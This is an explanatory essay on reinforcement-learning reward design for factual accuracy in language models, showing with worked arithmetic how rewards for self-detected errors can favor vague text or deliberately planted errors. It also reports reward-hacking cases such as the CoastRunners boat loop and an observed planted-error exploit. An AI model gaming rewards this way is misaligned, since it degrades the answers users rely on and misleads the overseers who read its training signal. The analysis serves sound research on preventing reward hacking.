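# How rewarding a language model for catching its own errors can make it vague

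## How reinforcement learning scores the claims a model makes

Large language models write fluent text that is often partly false. One way developers try to reduce these falsehoods is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers choose what the score measures. Some schemes reward a model for flagging or correcting its own errors, or penalize it for contradictions that an automatic checker finds, but give no reward for a statement that was right from the start. A model can then gain reward by producing errors to catch, and avoid the penalty by hiding contradictions or writing sentences too vague to turn out false.

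Researchers do not seem to have published an experiment in which they reward a model only for flagging its own contradictions and then count the specific claims it stops making. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with closely related rewards, so it matters which reward each one used.

### One prompt, four responses

Researchers call the model under training the *policy*. For any prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response. The *reward* is the number a response receives, and an update rule uses rewards to shift those probabilities during training. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes one family of update rules as the de facto standard for models that reason before answering. The best-known member of that family is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024.

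GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and scores each one relative to the others. Suppose the prompt asks for a short biography of Ada Renner, an invented chemist, and the model writes four versions.

| Response | Reward | Reward minus group mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +0.2 | +1.41 |
| B | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.5 | −0.2 | −1.41 |

The group mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.14. A response's *advantage* is its score minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. The update raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in response A and lowers the probability of every token in D. Responses B and C scored 0.7, the same as the mean, so they don't push the model in either direction. Two limits keep the update small. Changing a token's probability beyond a cap brings no further benefit, and the model is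 penalized for drifting away from a reference copy of itself.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the advantage depends entirely on how a response compares with its peers on the same prompt. Add 0.3 to all four rewards and the advantages stay exactly as they were. Give all four the same reward and there is nothing to learn from; Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, set the advantage to zero in that case. A response gains only by beating its siblings, so a payment that every sibling collects has no effect, while a small payment that only one collects can have a large one. Shrink the gaps in the table from 0.2 to 0.002 and the division restores the advantages to +1.41 and −1.41. (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues use a variant that subtracts the mean and leaves out the division.)

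All the tokens of a response also share one advantage. If response A contains a wrong date but still scores higher than the others, training reinforces the wrong date along with the rest of the response.

### From a paragraph to a list of verdicts

For a mathematics problem the reward is easy to compute, because a program can compare the final answer with the known one. A biography has no single right answer. Scoring schemes for this kind of text often rely on a *checker*, a program or model that compares claims with evidence, or with each other, and returns a verdict. Take this version of the Renner biography:

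Ada Renner earned a doctorate in chemistry at Vienna in 1954. In 1958 she moved to Toronto, where she wrote a textbook on corrosion. She held three patents.

VeriScore, introduced in *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), is a widely used checker that works in stages. First, a language model goes through the text sentence by sentence, with up to three sentences of context before and one after, and rewrites each claim so that it can be understood alone. For example, "she" becomes "Ada Renner" and "there" becomes "in Toronto". The model extracts only *checkable claims*, which are statements specific enough that evidence could show them to be false. VeriScore's working definition is a statement that describes a single event or state, with any details of time and place needed to identify it. This excludes opinion, advice and fiction. The first four sentences of the biography yield one claim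 each, but the fifth yields none, so it never receives a verdict.

Each claim then serves as a search query. A second model reads up to ten results and judges whether they support the claim, contradict it or are inconclusive. Suppose an encyclopedia entry confirms the doctorate and the textbook, gives a different year for the move, 1962, and doesn't mention patents. Two claims are supported, one is contradicted and one is inconclusive. Song and colleagues merge the last two verdicts into a single label, "unsupported", because contradictions were rare. When human annotators judged 320 claims against search results, they found 55% supported, 2.8% contradicted and about 42% inconclusive. An "unsupported" verdict therefore usually means that the results neither confirmed nor contradicted the claim. A reward based on these verdicts penalizes a true but obscure claim as much as a false one.

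Two numbers summarize the result. *Factual precision* is the share of a response's checkable claims that the evidence supports, here two out of four, or 0.5. *Detail level* is the number of supported claims, here two. Now replace the sentences about Toronto and the patents with "Later years opened new horizons for her", and let the textbook sentence stand without its location. The checker finds two claims and supports both. Precision rises to 1.0 and the detail level stays at two, although the model has learned nothing new about Renner. The reader has lost a wrong date, and also a count of patents that may well have been right. (Rewards built on precision alone invite this kind of substitution.)

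Extraction is imperfect and can let through claims that are too vague to check. Song and colleagues give the example of a claim that a journal published "a systematic review" on nicotine in 2019, without identifying the review. The extractor kept the claim, but the annotators could not settle whether it was true. A sentence that refers vaguely to a fact may therefore lower the response's score, while a sentence with no factual content does not. Responses can contain many sentences of this second kind. In GPT-4's responses, the extractor found 2.08 checkable claims per sentence of biography but 0.03 per sentence of creative fiction, or about one claim in a story of average length (34 sentences).

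This kind of checker also cannot detect omissions, because it examines only what the response contains. To detect them, it needs a list of what the response should have contained. Li and colleagues compile this list from facts that the model could already state before training and that Wikipedia supports. Their checker marks each item as consistent, contradictory or missing.

This method of checking is only a few years old. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) split biographies into "atomic facts" and checked each against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's biographies contained about 4.4 of these facts per sentence, and Wikipedia supported 58% of them. SAFE, a 2024 successor, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. Both tools were designed to verify every statement in a text, including uncheckable ones such as "All My Sons has key themes", so VeriScore was restricted to checkable claims. *Only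 Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main metric, with GPT-5 reading the text.

Checkers like VeriScore were long too slow to use during training, where they must score thousands of responses. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues ran VeriScore's steps in parallel and cut the time per response from two minutes to under five seconds.

The evidence can also be inconsistent. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, drew 700 facts at random from English Wikipedia and confirmed that 23 (3.3%) conflicted with something else in the encyclopedia. They regard this as a lower bound because their search tool may have missed some conflicts. When a claim concerns one of these conflicting facts, the verdict can depend on which article the search for evidence returns.

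### Contradictions between a model's own statements

A *contradiction* may be a conflict between a claim and the evidence, like the 1958 date against the encyclopedia's 1962, or between two claims by the same model. Suppose the biography, which says Renner wrote her textbook in Toronto, ended with "Renner never worked outside Austria." A checker can detect that contradiction without a search, but it needs evidence to determine which statement is false. Finding no contradictions between a model's claims is weak evidence that they are true, because a biography can get every date wrong and still be consistent. A vague sentence, like the one about new horizons, also passes the check because it doesn't contradict anything.

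A checker can compare sentences two at a time or read the whole text at once. *Think Wider, Detect Sharper* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) points out that *n* sentences make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or 703 for a text of 38 sentences, and that pairwise checks often miss a conflict involving three sentences. Recent work therefore gives a model the full document and asks whether and where the text contradicts itself. The usual test is ContraDoc, a 2024 collection of 891 news stories, encyclopedia articles and works of fiction. Its creators introduced a single contradictory sentence into 449 of them and left the other 442 unchanged.

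The results from 2025 and early 2026 are not impressive. In *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, whether documents contradicted themselves. It caught 76% of the contradictory documents but also flagged 40% of the consistent ones. When it was asked to review its first answer, false alarms fell to 14% and catches to 67%. In *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025) tested Claude 3 and Llama models on sets of retrieved documents. These models were usually right when they reported a conflict, but they missed many. The mix of misses and false alarms seems to depend a good deal on the model, the prompt and the documents. People find the task hard too. Gokul and colleagues gave expert annotators 100 examples with a contradiction inside one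 document or between two, and they spotted 84.

Verdicts also change from one run to the next. Chen, Lyu and colleagues had a small Llama model reason step by step about each ContraDoc text and name the offending sentence. Between any two runs, it was right both times or wrong both times on only about 60% of the texts. They argue that this happens because the model considers a different subset of sentences each time. They trained it with GRPO, rewarding correct verdicts that named the correct sentences, reasoning that covered more of the document, and proper format. Agreement between runs rose to 76%, and accuracy rose from 38.5% to 51.1%. The reward trained the model to find faults in documents supplied to it rather than in its own answers.

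Newer models are better at catching contradictions, though how much better depends on the contradiction. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) included a small formal task in which the stated relations between places on an imaginary map could not all be true. GPT-4o pointed out the problem in 15% of cases and the reasoning model o4-mini in 99%. Contradictions in ordinary prose are harder to catch. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on ContraDoc, asking for a verdict without an explanation. It missed 31% of the contradictory documents and flagged 13% of the consistent ones.

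GPT-6 Sol caught 93% of contradictions that were added as an extra sentence and 53% of those that replaced an existing one. It caught 90% of those involving a negation or a number, 71% of those involving other content or facts, and 40% of those involving a perspective or an emotion, so contradictions between softer statements are less likely to be caught. The model's stated confidence is not much help in telling its correct verdicts from its wrong ones. Across the five kinds of error that Liu and colleagues tested, it gave a confidence of at least 0.9 for 69% of its mistakes.

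All these contradictions were made by editing finished texts, so the rates may not carry over to slips a model makes in its own writing. They still give a rough idea of how reliable a reward based on the checker would be. Suppose a response earns 1 if the checker finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds one, and all four sibling responses are consistent. At a false-alarm rate of 13%, and if the alarms are independent, there is a 43% chance that the checker flags at least one response. If it flags exactly one, the false alarm gives that response an advantage of −1.73 and the other three an advantage of +0.58.

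### Three things a reward can pay for

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for being right, for flagging an error, or for having no error found. These rewards can favor different responses when responses compete. The table below scores four responses about Renner's move to Toronto, which took place in 1962. The first column gives a reward of 1 if the date the response settles on is correct. The second gives 1 if the model catches an error of its own. The third gives 1 if a checker that reads only the response finds no contradiction in it, assuming the checker counts two different dates as a contradiction even when the second corrects the first. The numbers in brackets are GRPO advantages.

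| Response | Final date correct | Own error flagged | No contradiction found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 1962 | 1 (+1.00) | 0 (−0.58) | 1 (+0.58) |
| Gives 1958, then corrects it to 1962 | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (+1.73) | 0 (−1.73) |
| Gives 1958 | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−0.58) | 1 (+0.58) |
| "Later years opened new horizons for her" | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−0.58) | 1 (+0.58) |

An *avoidance reward* is a reward that is higher when the error is never made. The first and third columns fit this definition only partly. In the first, the correct response scores higher than the one that leaves 1958 uncorrected, but the same as the one that made the error and repaired it. In the third, the correct response scores higher than the repaired one, but the same as both the uncorrected error and the empty sentence.

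The middle column shows a *detection reward*, which the model receives for flagging or correcting an error it has made. Under this reward, the response that was right from the start gets the same negative advantage as the one that was simply wrong, and training reinforces only the response that began with a mistake.

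## Why paying for caught errors gives no reason to avoid them

The Renner example had one prompt and four hand-picked responses. A short expected-value calculation shows how a detection reward treats claims in general and how large a bonus would fix the problem. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any training run.

### What an average claim is worth

Suppose a model writes a checkable claim and can then flag it as mistaken. The claim is wrong with probability *p*. The model flags a wrong claim with probability *q* and a right one, by mistake, with probability *f*. A checker then sets the payments, and for now assume its verdicts are always correct:

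- A flag on a wrong claim earns *b*.
- A flag on a right claim costs *c*.
- A wrong claim with no flag costs *d*.
- A right claim earns a support bonus *a*, flagged or not. Under a plain detection reward, *a* is zero.

On average, then, a right claim is worth *a* − *fc* and a wrong one *qb* − (1 − *q*)*d*. Weighting each by how often it occurs gives the value of an average claim:

(1 − *p*)(*a* − *fc*) + *p*(*qb* − (1 − *q*)*d*)

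A sentence with nothing checkable in it, like the one about Renner's new horizons, is worth zero.

If *a* is zero, a right claim is worth −*fc*, which is zero if the model never flags right claims and negative otherwise. No choice of *b*, *c* or *d* makes it positive, so only wrong claims can raise the average above zero. If the reward for caught errors is too small to do that, claims lose reward on average and the best-scoring text contains none, which is the vagueness failure. If the reward is large enough, the whole gain comes from wrong claims, and training favors planted errors.

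Suppose a model is wrong 20% of the time (*p* = 0.2), flags 60% of its errors (*q* = 0.6) and flags 10% of its correct claims (*f* = 0.1). A false flag lowers the reward by 0.5, and an unflagged error lowers it by 1.

| Caught error pays (*b*) | Support bonus (*a*) | Right claim | Wrong claim | Average claim | What scores best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.06 | No checkable claims |
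| 1.5 | 0 | −0.05 | +0.50 | +0.06 | Wrong claims |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | +0.15 | −0.10 | +0.10 | Right claims |
| 1.5 | 0.2 | +0.15 | +0.50 | +0.22 | Wrong claims |

In the top row, 80 of every 100 claims are right and 20 are wrong. The model wrongly flags eight of the right ones, losing 4 points. It catches 12 of the wrong ones, earning 6 points, and misses the other eight, losing 8. The total is −6, so the model would have done better to write 100 empty sentences. If *b* is raised to 1.5, the 12 caught errors earn 18 points instead of 6 and the total becomes +6, but the model still loses 4 points on the 80 right claims.

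A bonus of 0.2 per supported claim adds 16 to either total. With *b* at 0.5 that is enough to make right claims the best thing to write. With *b* at 1.5 it isn't, because a wrong claim still earns 0.50 and a right one 0.15. The bonus would have to exceed 0.55 before right claims came out ahead. (Researchers have tried bonuses of this kind in training, and models have found ways to game them.)

Without a bonus, adjusting *b* only moves the model between vagueness and planting errors. As *b* rises from zero, wrong claims become worth more than right ones at about 0.58, and the average claim's value reaches zero at 1. Right claims are never the best option. A heavier penalty for missed errors doesn't help either. With *b* at 1.5 and *d* raised from 1 to 3, a wrong claim is worth −0.30, so planting accidental-looking errors no longer increases the reward, but the average claim is now worth −0.10,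 so the model again does best by being vague.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a similar experience with a reward that added points for various behaviors to points for a correct answer. At step 1302 of training, the reward was still rising while accuracy fell. The book concludes that adjusting the weights only moves the exploit elsewhere and that the reward needs a different form. It proposes a gate, under which the behaviors earn points only if the answer is correct. A gate would stop a model from collecting points for flags while leaving the answer wrong, but it would not stop the model from planting errors to correct. The response that gives 1958 and corrects it to 1962 ends with the correct year, so it still earns points for the flag, which the response that gave 1962 at once cannot earn.

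The table also understates the danger because it assumes that errors are accidents and that the model catches 60% of them. If training has turned "give a wrong year, then correct it" into a routine, the model catches nearly all the errors it plants, and *q* for those errors is close to 1. A planted error is then worth the full *b*. In the top row and the third row that is 0.5, more than a right claim earns in either, so a low *b* protects only until the model learns the routine. To rule the routine out, a right claim has to earn more than a caught error. With the same rate of false flags, *a* must exceed 0.55 when *b* is 0.5, and 1.55 when *b* is 1.5. Self-correction training that rewards repairing a flawed first answer can lead a model to degrade that answer, and *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) reports this exploit from its own code.

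### A boat that never finishes the race

A reward loop is a reward that a model can collect repeatedly by undoing and redoing the same thing. The best-known case is in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players score by hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

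A model rewarded for detecting its own errors can keep earning the reward by making new errors and then catching them.

Language models also exploit loops like this. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes models that earn partial credit for steps in a mathematical solution and frequently repeat early steps that are known to score. Its countermeasure is a penalty of 0.3 when the grading model marks the reasoning as circular and the response never reaches the right answer. Because the penalty is fixed, a loop that collects more than 0.3 would still increase the total reward.

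A designer could also reward at most one flag per response, however many errors the model catches. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which concerns rewards written by language models for tasks where success is rare, points out that a one-time bonus prevents repeated collection but can still change which behavior scores best. Here, the highest-scoring response would contain one planted error. Making the reward for a flag small may not help much either, since GRPO rescales the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt.

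### Charging for the error as well as paying for the repair

There is a way to add rewards for intermediate steps without creating loops. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied rewards that designers add to speed up learning, a practice known as reward shaping. They asked which additions leave the best behavior unchanged. Their answer, *potential-based shaping*, starts by giving every state a number, its potential, written Φ. For a text, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. Each step from an old state *s* to a new state *s*′ then earns an added reward of

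γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where γ, the discount factor, is a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When γ is 1, a step that raises the potential by 3 earns 3, and a step that lowers it by 3 costs 3.

In the sum over a whole sequence of steps, the potential of every intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the result as the original total plus γ^*T*Φ(*s*_*T*) − Φ(*s*_0), where *T* is the number of steps. Every behavior begins in the same state, so the starting potential shifts all totals equally and leaves the ranking of behaviors unchanged. The final term could change the ranking, but it goes to zero in an endless task with bounded potentials and γ below 1. In a task that ends, the designer has to remove it, usually by setting the potential of the final state to zero.

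Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations* give an example with a bicycle. Each move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move toward the goal. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back loses 1, so the rider can go forward and back forever, earning 1 point per round trip. If the designer instead adds the change in a potential that rises by 3 with each step toward the goal, a move forward still earns 2 but a move back loses 4. The round trip then loses 2, as it did before the designer added anything. Klassen also quotes a real case from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), who rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding toward a goal and did not penalize it for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 meters in radius around its starting point.

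A plain detection reward has the same flaw, because it rewards the model for correcting an error but doesn't penalize it for making one. We can fix this by setting the potential to minus the number of uncorrected errors in the text so far, with γ = 1. Writing that Renner moved in 1958 then lowers the potential from 0 to −1, which gives a reward of −1. Correcting the year to 1962 raises the potential back to 0, which gives a reward of +1. The total is 0, the same as for a response that gave 1962 at once.

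If the model never corrects the year, the text ends with a potential of −1. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews the conditions behind the theorem and notes that a nonzero potential at the end can change what the learner converges to. Resetting the potential to zero gives back the 1 that the model lost for the error. Shaping in its strict form therefore adds no net reward or penalty for uncorrected errors, and the penalty for them has to come from the ordinary reward, as *d* does in the illustration.

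If the model loses *b* when it makes an error and gets *b* back either when it flags the error or at the end, *b* drops out of the formula. A wrong claim is worth −(1 − *q*)*d*, or −0.40, whether *b* is 0.5 or 1.5. Planting errors no longer brings a net gain, even with *q* at 1. But without a support bonus the average claim is now worth −0.12, twice the loss in the top row of the table, so the incentive to write vague text is stronger than before. If the designer skips the refund at the end, the loss grows to 0.16 with *b* at 0.5 and 0.24 with *b* at 1.5. Shaping does reduce the support bonus needed to fix this. With the refund in place, any bonus above 0.15 makes the average claim worth making, and right claims always earn more than wrong ones.

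The result is simpler still under GRPO, because the whole response receives one score. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) finds that the potential differences across a complete response add up to the potential of the final text, given a potential of zero for the bare prompt. With the error-counting potential, this sum is minus the number of uncorrected errors. Of the four responses about Renner's move, the one that leaves 1958 uncorrected scores −1 and the other three score 0. The advantages are −1.73 for the uncorrected error and +0.58 each for the right answer, the repaired answer and the vague sentence about new horizons. Planting an error and repairing it no longer earns more than giving the right answer, and the vague sentence earns as much as either.

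### What the theorem does and doesn't guarantee

Ng and colleagues proved their result for any potential, however poorly chosen. So when the potential comes from a fallible checker, a wrong verdict may slow learning but can't change which behavior is best. Ordinary rewards lack this protection. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that when a language model supplies step-by-step rewards in any other form, its bad outputs can change which behavior is best.

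Plain rewards can still work well in practice. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Dense Rewards from Language Model Critic* (Cao, Shu and colleagues, 2024) used a second language model to pick out good and bad passages in a response. The method gave each word or word fragment a score of 1 in a good passage and −1 in a bad one, then scaled these scores down and added them to the main reward. Models learned to avoid toxic language from fewer examples than with the main reward alone. But these rewards are not differences in potential, so the theorem gives no guarantee about what longer training would favor.

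The protection also depends on using the same verdict for the penalty and for the reward that cancels it. If the checker overlooks an error when the model makes it but confirms it once the model flags it, the model gets the reward without the penalty. GPT-6 Sol missed 31% of contradictory documents in the tests by Liu and colleagues. If a checker overlooked errors at that rate and then confirmed every flag, a planted error would earn 0.31*b* on average, so the model would again have a reason to plant errors. Checking the finished text once and using that list of errors for both the penalty and the reward avoids this. It takes more checking than a detection reward alone, because penalizing errors requires a verdict on every claim, not only on those the model flags.

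A reward without the potential-based form can still work. Ng and colleagues showed only that any other addition may change the best behavior unless the designer knows more about the task. The rewards in the third row of the table, for example, aren't potential-based, but they still favor right claims for a model that catches 60% of its errors. The theorem also doesn't describe the course of training. Bahrpeyma cites work by Müller and Kudenko (2025) in which adding a constant to every potential measurably improved learning with neural networks, although in theory it should make no difference.

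An experiment on mathematical reasoning comes closest to testing what happens when errors aren't penalized. *SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026) compared two rewards for progress toward a correct answer, neither of which depends on flagging claims. Both split a chain of reasoning into segments. At each boundary, the model finishes the problem several times, and the share of correct answers is called the potential. One reward, from an earlier method called MRT, gives each segment of a successful solution a bonus proportional to 1 minus the potential at its start. A segment that starts from a worse position therefore gets a larger bonus, and the model isn't penalized for getting into that position.

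Three segments that start from potentials of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.75 receive a total reward of 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.25 = 1.15, before scaling. If the middle segment starts from 0.1 instead, the total rises to 1.65, though the solution has only become more roundabout. Rewarding the difference in potential gives 0.5 in both cases, since both solutions go from 0.5 to 1.

Ai and colleagues used a potential difference of this kind as their reward, with a heavier discount for longer segments. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model under this reward and under MRT's, and tracked how often the potential fell from one boundary to the next. The rate declined steadily under their reward, but under MRT's it was erratic and spiked late in training. They interpret the spikes as detours that let the model earn reward for recovering. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. It consists of training curves from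 one small model, and they did not check whether ordinary instability caused the spikes. Elsewhere, the paper describes MRT's reward as not hackable.

Their experiments also show that too large a penalty can harm performance. The discount penalizes long segments, and when Ai and colleagues raised its maximum from 10% to 30%, solutions to competition problems became more than a quarter shorter and performance collapsed. They think the model was cutting its reasoning short to avoid the penalty. Penalizing each checkable claim could shorten answers in the same way.

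### Three assumptions behind the arithmetic

The calculation assumes that the model has some information about which of its claims are risky, which lets training favor some claims over others. With the flagging rates held fixed, in the third row of the table a claim is worth making as long as its chance of being wrong is below 60%. (A reward for factual precision also creates a cutoff, but one that depends on the rest of the response.) In the second row, a claim is worth making only if its chance of being wrong is *above* 9%, so training removes the safest claims first. In the top row, no claim is worth making, whatever its risk.

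Without that information, every claim looks 20% likely to be wrong, and the model can only guess which ones to flag. If the reward for a caught error is 0.5, each extra flag lowers the score by 0.1 on average, so the model does best by never flagging, and each claim lowers its score by 0.2 on average. If the reward is 1.5, each extra flag raises the score by 0.1 on average, so the model does best by flagging everything, but each claim still lowers its score by 0.1 on average. Vague text scores higher in both cases. The bonus of 0.2 that solved the problem in the third row is no longer enough, since a claim the model never flags now scores −0.04 on average. Real models presumably fall somewhere between having this information and lacking it. A model can plant errors without much of this information, because a year picked at random is almost certainly wrong.

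The illustration sets the value of vague text at zero, but developers often combine several rewards, and one of them might penalize unhelpful answers. In the top row, a penalty of just over 0.06 per vague sentence would make specific claims the better choice. The most obvious source of such a penalty is a reward model, which is trained on human preferences to score how good a response is.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested how reward models score vague answers. They took 100 questions, mostly about language technology, and had GPT-4o rewrite answers to make many broad statements instead of a few specific ones. They also had the other version of each answer rewritten, so that both had gone through the same process. Four reward models then scored each pair, and people chose between the two answers. On vagueness, the reward models disagreed with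 the human majority more than half the time, and they favored the vague version more than people did. Commercial models used as judges showed a similar bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements are harder to prove false and so are penalized less in the data that reward models learn from.

The vague answers that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested still made broad claims, so the test doesn't show how a reward model would score a text with nothing checkable in it. The reward models also shared a training dataset and may have shared its quirks. But if their preference for vague answers extends to such texts, vagueness would make a text score higher. A bonus of more than 0.10 per sentence would cancel the advantage that specific claims have in the third row. The preference can be at least partly corrected. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the reward models on extra examples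 in which the vague answer lost, the models' disagreement with people over vagueness fell by 22.8 percentage points.

Training can favor a vaguer response only if the sibling responses differ in how specific they are. The vaguer one doesn't have to be empty. In the top row, a biography with ten claims has an expected score of −0.60 and one with four claims −0.24, so a sibling that says less has a small advantage. A single claim can score anywhere from −1 to +0.5, so chance will often outweigh that advantage within one group, but over thousands of groups it should add up. If the model's responses hardly vary in detail, or if the penalty for drifting from the reference copy is strong, the model could become vague slowly or might not do so at all. This is less of an obstacle to reinforcing planted errors, since in the illustration 12 of every 100 claims are already errors that the model goes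 on to catch.

Models differ in how readily they find such exploits. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, built to study how reward hacking emerges. Reinforcement learning produced less hacking than the researchers had expected. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they trained tend not to carry an exploit from one problem to the next. When they trained models directly on examples of hacking, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalized the habit much more readily than Qwen 3 did. Coding exploits are also more unusual than vague sentences, which most models write without any encouragement.

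## Producing errors in order to correct them

Planted errors should be most likely in self-correction training, which rewards a model for turning a wrong answer into a right one. Researchers have done most of this work on mathematics, code and exam questions, where a program can test each answer, so they can easily look for planted errors by checking whether first answers are getting worse. But a vague answer earns no credit on these tasks, so the experiments provide little evidence about vagueness.

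### A bonus for improving on the first attempt

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, introduced SCoRe, a method that trains a model to attempt each problem twice. Between the attempts, the model is told that its solution might contain an error and that it should write a corrected version, in the same words whether the first attempt was right or wrong. Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of a set of competition mathematics problems at the first attempt but only 41.4% at the second, because it replaced far more right answers with wrong ones than the reverse.

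Kumar and colleagues first tried rewarding only correct second attempts. Both attempts improved, but the gap between them did not grow. The model learned to give its best answer first and then leave it unchanged. They call this behavior collapse and count it as a failure, because they wanted the model to learn to correct wrong first answers on new problems. But the outcome is close to ideal for a designer who worries that the model will plant errors in order to correct them.

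SCoRe is built to prevent it. In the first stage of training, only the second attempt earns a reward, and a penalty holds the first attempt close to what the original model would have written. In the second stage, each attempt earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the second attempt also earns a bonus of

α(*r*₂ − *r*₁)

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the rewards for the two attempts and α is 10. A penalty for drifting from the original model remains, but for mathematics it is ten times weaker than the one that held first attempts in place.

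| First attempt | Second attempt | Reward for first | Reward for second, with bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −10 | −9 |

Judged by the total, a wrong answer followed by a right one is worth more than five times as much as two right answers. It comes out ahead whenever α is above 1. With α at 10, a model that deliberately spoiled its right answers would gain on average as long as it recovered more than 18% of them. (Some rewards for stated confidence can also make a wrong answer pay, by a different route.)

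The bonus resembles potential-based shaping but applies only to the second step, where it equals the change in a potential that is 10 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Full shaping would also apply to the step from no answer to a first answer, adding 10 when that answer is right. Two right answers would then total 12, compared with 11 for an error and its correction.

The way SCoRe assigns credit protects against this. Kumar and colleagues train each attempt on its own immediate reward, so the first attempt is rewarded only for being right, and the bonus affects only the second. They also tried crediting the first attempt with 80% of the second attempt's reward, with the bonus multiplier α set to 1. A wrong first answer that the model then repaired still received slightly less than a right one, 1.6 against 1.8, and the model went back to leaving its answers unchanged. With α at 10,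 the rewards would be 8.8 and 1.8, but they report no test of that combination.

The results for SCoRe show no clear sign of planted errors. After training, the model solved 60.0% of the mathematics problems at the first attempt and 64.4% at the second. A version trained without the bonus also solved 60.0% at the first attempt, but only 62.6% at the second. The bonus therefore seems to have improved second attempts without making first attempts worse. A model trained on single attempts solved slightly more problems at the first attempt (61.8%, or nine more out of 500). On a programming test, SCoRe training lowered first-attempt accuracy from 53.7% to 52.4%, a difference of two problems out of 164, and raised second-attempt accuracy from 56.7% to 64.6%.

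*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* repeated SCoRe on two open models, again with α at 10. Averaged over nine benchmarks, Qwen3-8B's first answers improved from 53.3% to 55.3%, about as much as under the other methods. Gemma-2 9B's improved from 27.0% to 32.9%, but reached about 37% under four other rewards. Around 5% of its first attempts under SCoRe also failed the format check, against less than 2% in every other case, and an unreadable first attempt counts as wrong. Planted errors could explain Gemma's results, but so could the training itself, since SCoRe held first attempts near the original model for half of it, leaving them less time to improve, and the three training runs differed widely.

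### Arguing against one's own answer

*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* proposes a method called Self-Disagreement. The model first answers a question. It then argues against that answer, whether or not it was right, in a separate context and without access to the correct answer. Finally, it judges whether the answer proposed in that argument is correct and gives its own final answer. Training never rewards the arguing step, so it doesn't encourage the model to raise weak objections that are easy to dismiss.

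A correct first answer adds 1 to the total, a correct final answer adds 1 and a correct ruling adds 0.4. Giving up a right answer subtracts 0.5, and so does rejecting a correct challenge and ending up wrong. The final answer counts double when both the first answer and the challenge were wrong, because the model then has to find the right answer by itself. If the program can't read the first answer or the ruling, the total becomes −0.75, which removes the option of saying nothing definite. The table shows the totals when the ruling is correct.

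| First answer | Challenge | Final answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right or wrong | Right | 2.4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 2.4 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 1.4 |
| Right | Right or wrong | Wrong | 0.9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 0.4 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | −0.1 |

Under this reward, planting an error can earn as much as a correct first answer but never more. During training, 38% of the challenges to wrong first answers were correct. At that rate, a model that planted an error and always recovered would average about 2.0, compared with 2.4 for answering correctly the first time.

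The margin is so small that a modest change in the rewards can reverse it. The researchers also trained the model with a reward of only 0.5 for a right first answer and an extra 0.3 when it found a correction by itself. Being right throughout then earns 1.9, while a wrong first answer, a wrong challenge and a right final answer together earn 2.7. Even so, the model got 231 of 327 questions right at the first attempt with these rewards, compared with 232 with the main ones, in a single training run of each.

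The paper's appendix on reward hacking nonetheless describes planted errors as an exploit that "has been observed in this codebase". This evidence is direct but limited, because the appendix gives no figures for the incident and doesn't identify the reward that produced it.

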